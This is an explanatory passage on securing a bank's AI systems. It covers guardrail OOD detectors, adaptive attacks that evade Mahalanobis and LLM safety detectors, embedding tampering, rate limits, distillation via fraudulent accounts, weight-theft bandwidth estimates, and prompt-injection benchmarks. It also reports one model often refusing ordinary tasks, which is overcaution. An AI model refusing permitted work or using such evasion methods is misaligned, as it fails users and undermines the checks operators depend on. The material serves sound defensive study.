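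The precision is high because more than half the test prompts were attacks. The figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5 per cent, although the threshold would have flagged only 1 per cent of the training prompts. At that rate, the service with 100 attacks in a million daily requests would get about 35,000 false alarms a day, and roughly one alert in 360 would be an attack.

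The jailbreaks may also have been easier to detect than new ones, because the training set of known jailbreaks may have included similar disguises. Some disguises wrap a request in a long role-play scenario, and the detector's ordinary training prompts were very short, so it might partly be reacting to length. If so, it would also flag a customer who pastes in a long complaint.

When AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt, it updates itself through LoRA fine-tuning. For each type of jailbreak, Yang and colleagues kept 50 detected prompts for testing and fed the rest to the guardrail one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best defence rate after a median of 2 updates, while LlamaGuard, updated the same way, needed 4. AdaptiveGuard took longer to learn encoded text and prompts translated into Zulu. After the updates, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 85 per cent on ordinary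 prompts. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA reduced the score to 80 per cent.

This experiment updated the guardrail using only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified, so every training label was correct. In a live system, the detector would also flag harmless prompts. If the guardrail were trained to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, it would gradually start blocking ordinary customers, so the company would need a reliable way to label each prompt before the update.

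### Unlike which data?

It is fairly easy to say what lies outside a collection of ten kinds of photo, but harder to say what lies outside a language model's training data, which includes much of the web. That data covers almost every subject, many languages and plenty of published jailbreaks, so very few prompts concern something wholly absent from it. Yet almost every long prompt is a new combination of words. Even if the bank had a good way to compare a prompt with the pretraining data, it couldn't do so because the model's developer keeps that data private.

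Training on more data improves the features but doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues tested a large image model trained on internet-scale data against a difficult near-OOD dataset. Even the classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD examples fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

AdaptiveGuard's detector measures distance from the 19,138 prompts used to train the guardrail, rather than from the large collection of web pages GPT-2 learned from. Encoded text is therefore out-of-distribution (OOD) for the detector, however common it is on the web.

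The bank could use a year of customers' questions in the same way. A question about Roman history would then be OOD, even though the language model could answer it well. A question about a dispute deadline that changed last week would probably look normal, because thousands of customers have asked about deadlines in similar words. The model may still give the old deadline. The detector would help spot misuse by showing whether a question is typical for the assistant, but it wouldn't show whether the model can answer correctly.

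A reference set also goes out of date. When the bank launches a new card, honest questions about it will raise alarms until someone adds examples. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for groups of language-model agents that message each other. The system draws a Mahalanobis boundary around 95 per cent of past normal behaviour and moves it slowly as that behaviour changes. A separate set of attack detectors learns faster, and an energy score labels unfamiliar attacks as "unknown". Zhang and colleagues report that the system detected most new types of attack in simulations of 100 rounds, with few false alarms. But the attack detectors learn from the correct answer after each round, which someone would have to supply in a working system.

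## Does out-of-distribution detection stop a deliberate attacker?

A benchmark tests an OOD detector on a fixed set of inputs collected in advance. An attacker can change an input after each failure and needs only one harmful version that scores below the threshold.

Suppose the bank's detector flags any uploaded document with a score above 40. About 95 per cent of ordinary documents score below 40, while forged ones average 70, so the detector has a high AUROC. A forger whose invoice scores 70 can keep changing its layout and wording until a version scores 39 and gets through, even though the benchmark result is still correct for the documents in the benchmark.

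In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. This is often easy to automate, because most detector scores change smoothly as the input changes. Software can calculate which small change to each pixel would lower the score fastest, make those changes and repeat. OWASP warns that anomaly detection often fails against evasion, since attackers design their inputs to resemble normal ones. Detection is more likely to catch a conspicuous change, such as a patterned sticker on an object.

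Researchers have known about this weakness for years. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors for images altered to fool a classifier, and bypassed all ten with new attacks designed to evade them. A recent experiment ran a similar test on the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018.

### Wrecked images that keep their label

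Most attacks on image classifiers cause a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) instead made changes so large that people could no longer recognise the picture, but the classifier still gave it the correct label.

The attack starts with a photo that the classifier labels correctly. Software repeatedly changes the pixels to keep the classifier confident in that label. Whenever the picture becomes too similar to the original, the software makes it more different. After 60 steps, a photo of a horse can look like coloured static while the classifier still labels it "horse" with almost 100 per cent confidence.

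Five volunteers recognised 85 per cent of the original photos, which are 32 pixels wide, but only 8 per cent of the most heavily altered ones. The second figure is very rough because it comes from 12 judgements. The classifier, a common image network called ResNet-18, labelled all the altered photos correctly.

An OOD detector should flag these pictures, because the training data contained nothing like them. The table shows Borji's results on CIFAR-10, with each threshold set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary photos.

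| Images | Flagged by highest probability (%) | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, an ordinary OOD dataset | 53 | 70 |
| Photos with small changes that cause a wrong label | 0 | 98 |
| Wrecked photos, attacker unaware of the detector | 0 | 100 |
| Wrecked photos, attacker targeting Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0 |

The energy score also flagged none of the unaware attacker's photos. The attack keeps the classifier confident in one label, so the highest probability and the energy score look normal. Mahalanobis distance detected the change because the photos' features were still far from those of any normal photo.

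To evade the Mahalanobis detector, the attacker added the distance to the quantity that the software was already minimising. Even a very small weight on the distance reduced detection from 100 per cent to zero, and the classifier still gave every photo its original label. The changes to the photos were as large as before. The attack failed only when the attacker gave the distance much more weight, because reducing the distance then took priority over keeping the label.

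Using several similar detectors did not help. Borji attacked detectors at two layers of the network at the same time, including some with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and none flagged anything. The 100 per cent detection rate against the unaware attacker also depended on the network. On a vision transformer, a different type of image model, Mahalanobis distance caught only 43 to 50 per cent of the wrecked photos.

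The experiment supports the claim that someone with full access to a network can control its Mahalanobis score and its label at the same time. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could benefit from one of these photos, because they don't cause a wrong label. A bank employee would reject an invoice that looked like static, but software that processes uploads automatically might accept it.

### Unsafe requests to a language model

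*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on safe examples, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks. The detector takes as input the language model's activations at the end of its response. A second network converts those activations into 16,384 features, only a small share of which are active at once. The detector groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters with similar features. It then scores a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster, counting only the features that are active most often.

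On a fixed collection of harmful requests, toxic language and known attacks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.937 with LLaMA3-8B and 0.762 with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it caught only 46 per cent of the unsafe examples even with LLaMA3, and 29 per cent with Qwen2.

Chen and colleagues then tested the detector with 50 harmful requests and an existing automated method for getting around a model's refusals. The attack succeeded on 49 requests with LLaMA3 and 47 with Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of them. The attacker had optimised only against the refusals, so Chen and colleagues expect one who also targeted the detector's score to do at least as well.

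They explain that AUROC measures how well a detector ranks a fixed set of inputs, while an attack moves individual inputs below one threshold. Their analysis of the features found that safe and unsafe responses within a cluster activated almost the same features and differed mainly in how strongly. An attack may therefore need to change only the strength of a few features, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

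The detector missed all 50 requests, which would be unlikely if it caught more than about 6 per cent of such attacks. But the experiment used two fairly small models, and the attacker had access to their internal calculations. A customer who can only type into the bank's chat window would have a harder task. Chen and colleagues claim only that their detector can find new unsafe inputs from people who aren't adapting to it.

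### Detecting changes to stored embeddings

The bank knows what it has put in its own retrieval index, so it can check whether anyone has changed an embedding since the bank stored it. This is much simpler than judging whether the embedding looks unusual. The bank can't check customer messages the same way, because it can't know what a customer's next message should look like.

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) compares these two approaches. In its scenario, a dishonest employee can add documents to an index and read its backups. The employee hides confidential text in the embeddings by changing them slightly, then copies the backup. Software that scans for leaked documents would find only lists of numbers. None of the seven vector database products Wanger surveyed checked the integrity of stored embeddings by default.

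When a change noticeably moved an embedding's direction, at least one of two standard anomaly detectors trained on unaltered embeddings had an AUROC of 0.85 or more. Both detectors were no better than chance at spotting small rotations, which move the embeddings while preserving the distances between them. This held for five embedding models and three collections of text. Hiding more data required larger rotations, which were easier to detect. On a collection of medical documents, the better detector had an AUROC of at least 0.83 when each embedding carried 64 bytes of hidden data, and at least 0.99 at 128 bytes. So even an imperfect detector can limit how much an employee hides in each embedding.

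An informed attacker could remove much of that advantage. In a separate test, Wanger allowed changes to the embeddings up to a fixed size. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.89 and 1.00 against random changes, but both fell to zero when the attacker knew one of the detectors and optimised against it. The altered embeddings still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the originals.

An AUROC of zero means the detector rated every altered embedding as more normal than every unaltered one. A defender who noticed this could flag embeddings that looked too normal, but the attacker could then aim for the middle of the normal range. Wanger didn't test whether these optimised changes could also carry hidden data. The result shows that an informed attacker can defeat the detectors, but not that the employee could smuggle out a useful amount of text this way.

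### Signatures and their limits

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, applies digital signatures to embeddings. As soon as the embedding model produces an embedding, software hashes the embedding and the original text, then signs both hashes together with the model's name. Before using the embedding, the bank's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash, which reveals any change made after signing, even one that no anomaly detector would detect.

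This protection comes from the design of hashes and signatures, so it doesn't depend on testing against particular attacks. But it works only if the software performs every step. Checking the signature without recomputing the hash confirms who signed the record, but doesn't reveal a change to the embedding. If an embedding fails the check, Wanger recommends removing it from search results until the bank has created a new one from the original document.

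The bank also has to protect the signing key and the steps before signing. The signature will still be valid if someone alters a document before the software converts it into an embedding, or if the dishonest employee changes an embedding just before the software signs it. In Wanger's scenario, the employee can already write to the system that adds documents, so the bank must keep that person away from the signing step. A signed embedding can also pass the check if someone copies it and its text to another record, unless the signature covers the record's identity.

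Wanger's comparison supports using signatures to detect changes to stored embeddings, but not replacing OOD detection with signatures everywhere. A new card payment has no earlier approved version to compare with, and a thief using a customer's stolen login may send a message with valid credentials. Signatures can't help the bank decide whether the payment or the message is unusual.

### Stronger training

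Developers can respond to adaptive attacks by training the detector on them. In adversarial training, they alter the training images as an attacker might and teach the network to handle the altered versions correctly. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used this method to help a detector tell OOD images from familiar ones, even when an attacker had altered either kind. They also adjusted the training so that small changes to the network's weights would affect its performance less.

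With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, an ordinary Mahalanobis detector missed 17 per cent of OOD images without an attack and about 75 per cent under most of the attacks. The new detector missed an average of 28 per cent across unaltered images and five kinds of attack, compared with 43 per cent for ATD, an earlier defence. With the harder CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the new detector missed about half.

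This is an improvement, but it applies to small changes. The attacks could alter each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The total change in Borji's adaptive test was about seven times the largest total this limit allows. When Li and colleagues doubled the limit for one of the attacks, the miss rate roughly doubled. All five attacks are standard ways of fooling classifiers, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who targets the detector's own score.

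Li and colleagues also found that training a network against one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Borji's attack also evaded the Mahalanobis detector on an adversarially trained network, although that network was not trained with Li and colleagues' method. Stronger training makes some attacks harder, but a developer still has to test the finished detector with an attack written for it.

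### Secrecy and limited queries

Keeping the detector secret might help, but Borji's results suggest that hiding its exact settings isn't enough. A second Mahalanobis detector, which he fitted to different photos and didn't use in the attack, also flagged none of the adaptive attacker's images. The two detectors used the same network and formula, so this result doesn't show whether an attacker could evade an unknown type of detector. But the attack on Chen and colleagues' detector succeeded without using any information about the detector.

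Hiding the network may offer more protection, because an attacker who practised on a different one would often fail to keep the original label. When Borji tested wrecked photos made with one CIFAR-10 network on another, the second network kept the original label for only 23 to 50 per cent of them. For larger photos from ImageNet, the figure was about 10 per cent and fell to almost zero as the changes grew. Other kinds of attack transfer better between models, so hiding the network may not help against them.

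An attacker who can query a detector can also use its answers to train an imitation and practise on that. Wanger expects this to weaken his anomaly detectors but didn't measure by how much. Query limits slow this down, but they have less effect on an attacker who already understands the model. According to OWASP, an attacker with full knowledge typically needs about a tenth as many queries for evasion.

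The bank could also look for signs of trial and error across inputs instead of judging each one separately. OWASP recommends checking for a series of slightly different inputs from the same user, especially if the model's confidence gradually rises. A customer who uploads 60 slightly different versions of an invoice is suspicious even if every version looks normal. An attacker can make this pattern harder to spot by using several accounts, or avoid creating it by testing versions outside the bank's system.

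### Careless attackers, faults and drift

Many attackers won't write software to defeat a particular detector. Someone who reuses a known attack may not know that the bank has a detector. Borji's Mahalanobis detector caught 98 per cent of the ordinary altered photos, so it is still useful even though an expert could evade it.

OOD detection is even more useful for catching accidents, because a broken scanner doesn't adapt its output to evade the detector. If the scanner starts sending blurred pages to the assistant, the bank can find the fault before customers complain. A gradual rise in alerts about unusual payments can also show that the fraud classifier needs new training data, once someone has ruled out a slow attack.

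False alarms can make even this use impractical. Chen and colleagues tested the simpler version of their detector on two kinds of harmless text that its safe examples didn't include. It flagged 12 to 92 per cent of that text, depending on the language model. They then adjusted each cluster's scores using labels for 1 per cent of the unsafe examples and 1 per cent of the new harmless text (about 540 harmless examples). After that, the detector flagged at most about 4 per cent of the remaining harmless text.

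Chen and colleagues warn that an organisation troubled by false alarms may raise the detector's threshold, which will make it miss more unsafe inputs. Labelling small samples and adjusting the scores, as they did, avoids these extra misses.

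## Who may query the model, and who may copy it?

Most of the attacks described so far depend on access to the model. The forger who edits an invoice until it passes has to submit many versions, and Borji's attack on the Mahalanobis detector required full knowledge of the network. Access control limits who may use the running model, how often and for what purpose, and who can reach the file containing its weights.

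### Accounts, roles and keys

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a password and a code from the customer's phone. Authorisation then determines what that person may do. The bank would usually attach permissions to roles rather than individuals. A customer may ask the assistant about her own accounts. An employee who reviews payments may see full fraud scores, and a data scientist may run test payments through the classifier but may not release a real payment.

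Programs need identities too. RAND recommends giving each application only the access it needs and its own API token, a secret string that the program sends with every request. If the bank's website and phone app shared a token and a thief copied it, the bank couldn't cancel it without shutting down both. OWASP advises checking access at several points, such as the gateway, the application and the model itself, so that one mistake doesn't expose the model.

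These checks reduce the number of possible attackers and link each query to an account. They don't reveal what the account holder intends, or whether the person using the account is its owner. A customer can attack the assistant from her own account, and so can a thief who has tricked her out of her password. She may also upload a supplier's invoice without knowing it contains a hidden instruction. Authentication doesn't protect against that instruction, because her login is genuine.

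### How much a rate limit slows an attack

If an attack needs N queries and the attacker has k accounts, each limited to r queries a minute, the attack takes N/(k × r) minutes. In OWASP's example, sending 10,000 queries from one account at one a minute takes about seven days. With 50 accounts, each has to send only 200 queries, so the attack takes about 3.3 hours. A security team that reads its alerts every morning would have several chances to stop the slower attack, but might find the faster one already finished.

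A cap on total queries from all accounts may not help. Suppose the bank's customers send 100 queries a minute at the busiest time of day, so the bank sets the cap a little higher. At night, when customers send very few, the attacker's 50 queries a minute fit under the cap. A much lower cap would slow the attack but block honest customers during the day.

It is usually better to make extra accounts hard to get. OWASP suggests identity checks and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A bank already has to verify its customers, so an attacker who wants 50 accounts would need to steal them or recruit 50 people. A free chatbot that accepts any email address doesn't have that protection.

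Attacks vary greatly in how many queries they need. The table uses OWASP's rough figures to show how long each attack would take from one account at one query a minute.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Time from one account |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, with no knowledge of the model | Thousands | Most of a day or longer |
| Evasion, with full knowledge of the model | About a tenth as many | A few hours or longer |
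| Prompt injection developed by trial and error | Dozens to hundreds | Under an hour to several hours |
| Adversarial patch, a conspicuous local change such as a sticker | Tens | Under two hours |
| Membership inference about one known person | As few as one | A minute |
| Prompt injection with a ready-made text | One | A minute |
| Evasion prepared on a similar model | None before the attack itself | No delay |

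The rate limit does nothing about the last three, because the attacker needs only one query or does all the experimenting on another model.

The bank can't put an ordinary rate limit on its fraud classifier because the classifier has to score every payment as it arrives, which is why OWASP makes an exception for real-time fraud detection. The payment software can instead limit how many payments each card may attempt. If a thief tried 30 slightly different amounts on one card, the card would then stop working before the thief learned much about the classifier's threshold.

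### Detecting a suspicious series

A rate limit counts queries but doesn't compare them, so the bank also needs software that detects trial and error, such as the 60 versions of one invoice. An attacker could mix in unrelated questions to hide the pattern, so OWASP recommends measuring the similarity between all inputs within a period, not just between consecutive ones. Inputs that systematically cover everything the model can do suggest that someone is trying to copy it.

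An employee testing the assistant before a new release may behave much the same way. The first response should therefore be mild, such as slowing the account and alerting an analyst, unless the queries are clearly harmful. The bank can suspend the account if the analyst finds no innocent explanation.

This detection works only if the software can link queries from the same attacker. If an attacker spreads 10,000 queries across 50 accounts, the bank has to notice that those accounts share a device, a network address, a payment method or a schedule. The same problem arises on a far larger scale when one AI company tries to copy another's model.

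### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The new model imitates the original's behaviour, so a competitor can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of distilling the company's Claude models. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, violating Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

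These figures show why a limit on each account isn't enough. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, or roughly 11 hours at one a minute. A programmer might have as many over a few weeks of ordinary work.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the developers used commercial proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

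Individual prompts often looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic argues that such prompts revealed copying when variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To identify the copying, the company also used payment details, timing, network addresses and other data attached to the requests. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

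This is Anthropic's own account, and the company did not publish the data outsiders would need to check it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The numbers don't show how much the three developers' models improved, or how many customers the detection wrongly flagged.

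In response, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise this kind of traffic and had begun sharing signs of it with other companies. It tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the most common routes for fraudulent accounts. It was also working on making Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That would be a model-level control, and it would be difficult because a clear explanation that helps a customer is also a good training example.

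### Access that depends on verified identity

A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of software could come from its developer or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses a similar example to explain why the company began making access to some cybersecurity capabilities depend on the user's identity in February 2026. A classifier given only the request can't tell the two people apart, so it must either obstruct the developer or help the intruder. Information about who is asking can reduce these mistakes.

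OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The table shows the main levels of access, based on OpenAI's overview of the programme.

| Level | Who can get it | Main conditions | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | No special approval | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Identity or organisation checks; a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
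| Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Separate approval and stronger verification | Specialised cybersecurity models, and fewer refusals on more general models |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with further approval | Connections through the API only from approved network addresses | One of the specialised models |

Individuals who apply have to pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security expertise and the work they plan to do. Approved users may use the access only on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell it or build it into a product for customers, which also rules out the kind of proxy service Anthropic described. Even after approval, an administrator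 or user has to enable Daybreak for the work in question.

The physical key protects against account theft. A thief can trick someone into typing a password on a fake website, but the secret inside the key never leaves it. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the account's security settings or reset its password, so a thief can't talk them into it. The key doesn't stop a verified user from misusing their access.

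OpenAI's tests suggest that Red access allows far more than Blue access. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and is available only with Red access, completed 95.0 per cent.

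Blue access removes filters that run outside Sol, but Sol itself still refuses almost all of these requests. To get answers, a user needs permission to use a different model. OpenAI therefore combines a model-level control with a system-level one. Training makes Sol refuse, and an approval decision determines who can use the other model, which lacks most of those refusals. The test measured only how often the models would help, not how well OpenAI selects the people who receive Red access.

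The security company SpecterOps was an early user of GPT-5.6-Cyber. An earlier version went first to defenders of critical infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Anthropic took a more closed approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. In April 2026 it gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said the first partners had by then found more than 10,000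 serious flaws.

Both programmes have had problems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few members of a private chat group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. The Next Web reported that the group had kept using the model and had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the problem extended beyond them.

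If the reports are right, the group bypassed the selection process rather than getting through it by deception. Anthropic could vet some 50 organisations carefully and still lose control through a supplier that wasn't on the list. Each approved organisation also has its own employees and contractors, so many more people could pass on access than there are partners.

OpenAI's failure was in the verification itself. The company says it fixed a technical fault in the process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply. It has not said on its help page how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused them. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

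### Five levels of protection for the weights

All these controls depend on the model staying on computers its developer manages. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without an account, a rate limit or a log. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attackers each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate budget for one operation |
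|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

A developer can start by keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people access them. If 500 researchers can download the weights, an intruder needs to compromise only one of their laptops. Most of those researchers probably don't need the weights, because they only want to run or test the model. The developer can limit direct access to a small team and require two people to approve every copy.

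Everyone else can use a hardened interface, one of RAND's listed controls, which sits between users and the weights to prevent illegitimate copying. A researcher might send it a set of test questions and receive the model's answers and scores. If the interface has no command for reading or exporting the weights, someone who steals a researcher's account can't use it to download them directly. An intruder would have to find a flaw in the interface, so it should be small enough for security staff to examine thoroughly. RAND also suggests replacing the deployed model with a less capable one to limit what a thief could gain.

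Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before using them, and an intruder who controls the server could then read them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area of the hardware that even the server's administrator can't read. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which software is running, and a separate computer releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. This doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if an attacker can break the hardware's protection.

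Developers have said more about the security levels they aim for than the levels they have reached. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend protection for models with particular dangerous abilities. The recommendations ranged from level 2 for substantial help with cyberattacks to level 4 for automating AI research. The framework did not claim that the company already met them.

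In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. It said these were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This is close to RAND's level 3, but Anthropic did not claim to protect against the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's 2026 statement about Mythos concerned one incident in a supplier's systems, so it doesn't establish a security level for the weights.

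### How long a limited channel delays a thief

A large model's size gives the defender an advantage. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. An intruder could copy it in about 13 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second.

A server that answers questions in text needs much less capacity. If it serves 1,000 people at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, it sends out 200 kilobytes a second. Suppose the developer limits the server to exactly that rate. Copying one terabyte would then take

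1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 200,000 bytes per second = 5,000,000 seconds,

or about 58 days. The intruder would have to use the entire channel, so customers would stop receiving answers and someone would investigate. By hiding the theft in only a tenth of the traffic, the intruder could avoid such an obvious sign but would need about 19 months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

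The thief can cut the 19 months to about five by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, which reduces the file to a quarter of its size, often with only a modest loss of quality. An intruder who controls several servers could also save time by taking a different part of the file from each.

The limit is harder to use for a very large service. A million people receiving text at the same speed would need 200 megabytes a second in total, enough to carry the whole terabyte in 83 minutes. The developer therefore has to limit each server separately and watch for similar changes in traffic across many of them. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

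As with a rate limit on queries, the delay helps only if the developer detects the theft in time. But a thief who wants the real file has to move most of it, because the weights can't be guessed from a few well-chosen examples. Weight theft therefore has no equivalent of a prompt injection that works on the first attempt.

### What remains when the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control over who uses it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that publishing weights removes every restriction at the point of service. Identity checks, rate limits, monitoring and output classifiers run on the developer's servers, while the downloaded model runs elsewhere. The developer can't suspend a user or reliably fix a safeguard in copies people already have, and taking the file off a website doesn't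 delete those copies.

When someone copies a model's weights, the copy keeps only the protections built into the weights. This favours filtering the training data over teaching the model to refuse, because O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning undoes filtering much more slowly.

A bank that runs an open-weight model can still put its own logins and limits around its assistant. These protect the bank's data and refunds, but an attacker can download the same model and test attacks on it privately. The bank's rate limit then no longer slows the search for a prompt injection that works, though the attacker still has to guess the bank's instructions and the other checks around the model.

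Publishing also has security advantages. Outside researchers can examine a model's activations, train it further and test defences that its developer might have overlooked. Chen, Kur and colleagues could show that their detector failed against an optimised attack because they had full access to the models. The bank can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so a customer's complaint never has to reach another company. It can keep using a version it has tested, even if the developer changes its prices or goes out of business.

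Another argument is that restrictions achieve little once similar abilities are available elsewhere. Zhuo and colleagues note that restricted models can leak, and that others can copy or independently rebuild them. When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it predicted that many models with cybersecurity abilities, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. On this view, keeping one model private mainly gives defenders a head start.

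The value of that head start depends on what the model can do that public models cannot. A model weaker than existing open ones gives attackers almost nothing new. But if a developer publishes the first model that can reliably break into well-defended systems, everyone gets it before defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, and the developer cannot take it back. If the developer restricts access first, approved users can look for those flaws, and the developer can still publish the model later.

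Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to obtain capable models despite access controls, but they still propose restricting access. They want defenders to build AI agents that can attack software, confine those agents to closed test networks with audits, and use what they learn to train other agents that can only defend.

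## Can the model enforce limits on what it may reach, or must the system?

A login establishes who is using the bank's assistant, but it doesn't limit what the assistant does with its own access to letters and payments. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a program may read, from action control, which governs its inferences, tool use and actions as they happen. Developers have tried to teach the model both kinds of limit. They have also built software outside the model that enforces the limits whatever text the model produces.

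### Permissions taught to the model

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which it puts their instructions above the customer's and ignores instructions in documents or tool results. StruQ, from 2024, marks the boundary between instructions and data more clearly by putting them in separate parts of the prompt. SecAlign, from 2025, trains the model to prefer safe answers over ones that follow a planted instruction. Spotlighting needs no training, because software marks or encodes the untrusted text to make its origin easier for the model to recognize.

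*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five models resist planted instructions with only their own defences. It adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading material that contains attacks. GPT-4.1 did what the attacker wanted in 36.1 per cent of 949 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.6 per cent. The newer Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

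The newer models did far better, but the test doesn't show which training method caused the improvement. Weak ability or general caution can also lower the rate of successful attacks. Only 2.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, perhaps because a model that completed just 28 per cent of ordinary tasks also failed at many of the attacker's. Fable 5 often refused ordinary tasks, so some of its resistance may be general caution. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's rate of zero as immunity, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

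A developer could also train a model to answer according to the user's role, using examples in which it tells employees a fraud score but refuses to tell customers. The same weights would hold the information for both, so a customer could get the employees' information by getting around the refusal. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that keeping training data secret from a model's users conflicts with making the model useful to them. They recommend leaving private data out of training, or fine-tuning a model on it and letting only authorised people see that model's answers. The bank could run one model for employees and another for customers, and its login software would choose between them.

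### Two limits that training can't remove

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a model-level defence can't guarantee a near-zero success rate for attacks, though better training might achieve one. Suppose the assistant reads a note that orders a £240 refund. The note could have been written by the head of the disputes team, who is authorised to order refunds, or by a fraudster using exactly the same words. The user's request and every other token are identical in both cases.

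A deterministic rule that uses only the request and model-level information has the same inputs in both cases, so it must make the same decision. If it allows the refund, it allows an unauthorised action in the fraudster's case, and if it refuses, it blocks an authorised one in the manager's. Only the recorded author distinguishes the two cases, and that record is outside the model.

A rule that refused everything would never allow an unauthorised action, so the proof shows only that a model-level rule can't both block the fraudster's refund and allow the manager's. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the rule would allow each refund with the same probability.

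If trusted software adds the author's name to the prompt, a well-trained model could tell the two prompts apart. A name written in the note itself would not help, because the fraudster can write it too. But even a reliable name gives no guarantee under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's worst-case assumption that the model might do anything with the text it receives.

Real models behave much better than the worst case. A small failure rate may be acceptable when the assistant only answers questions about opening hours, but it is harder to accept when the assistant can issue refunds, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

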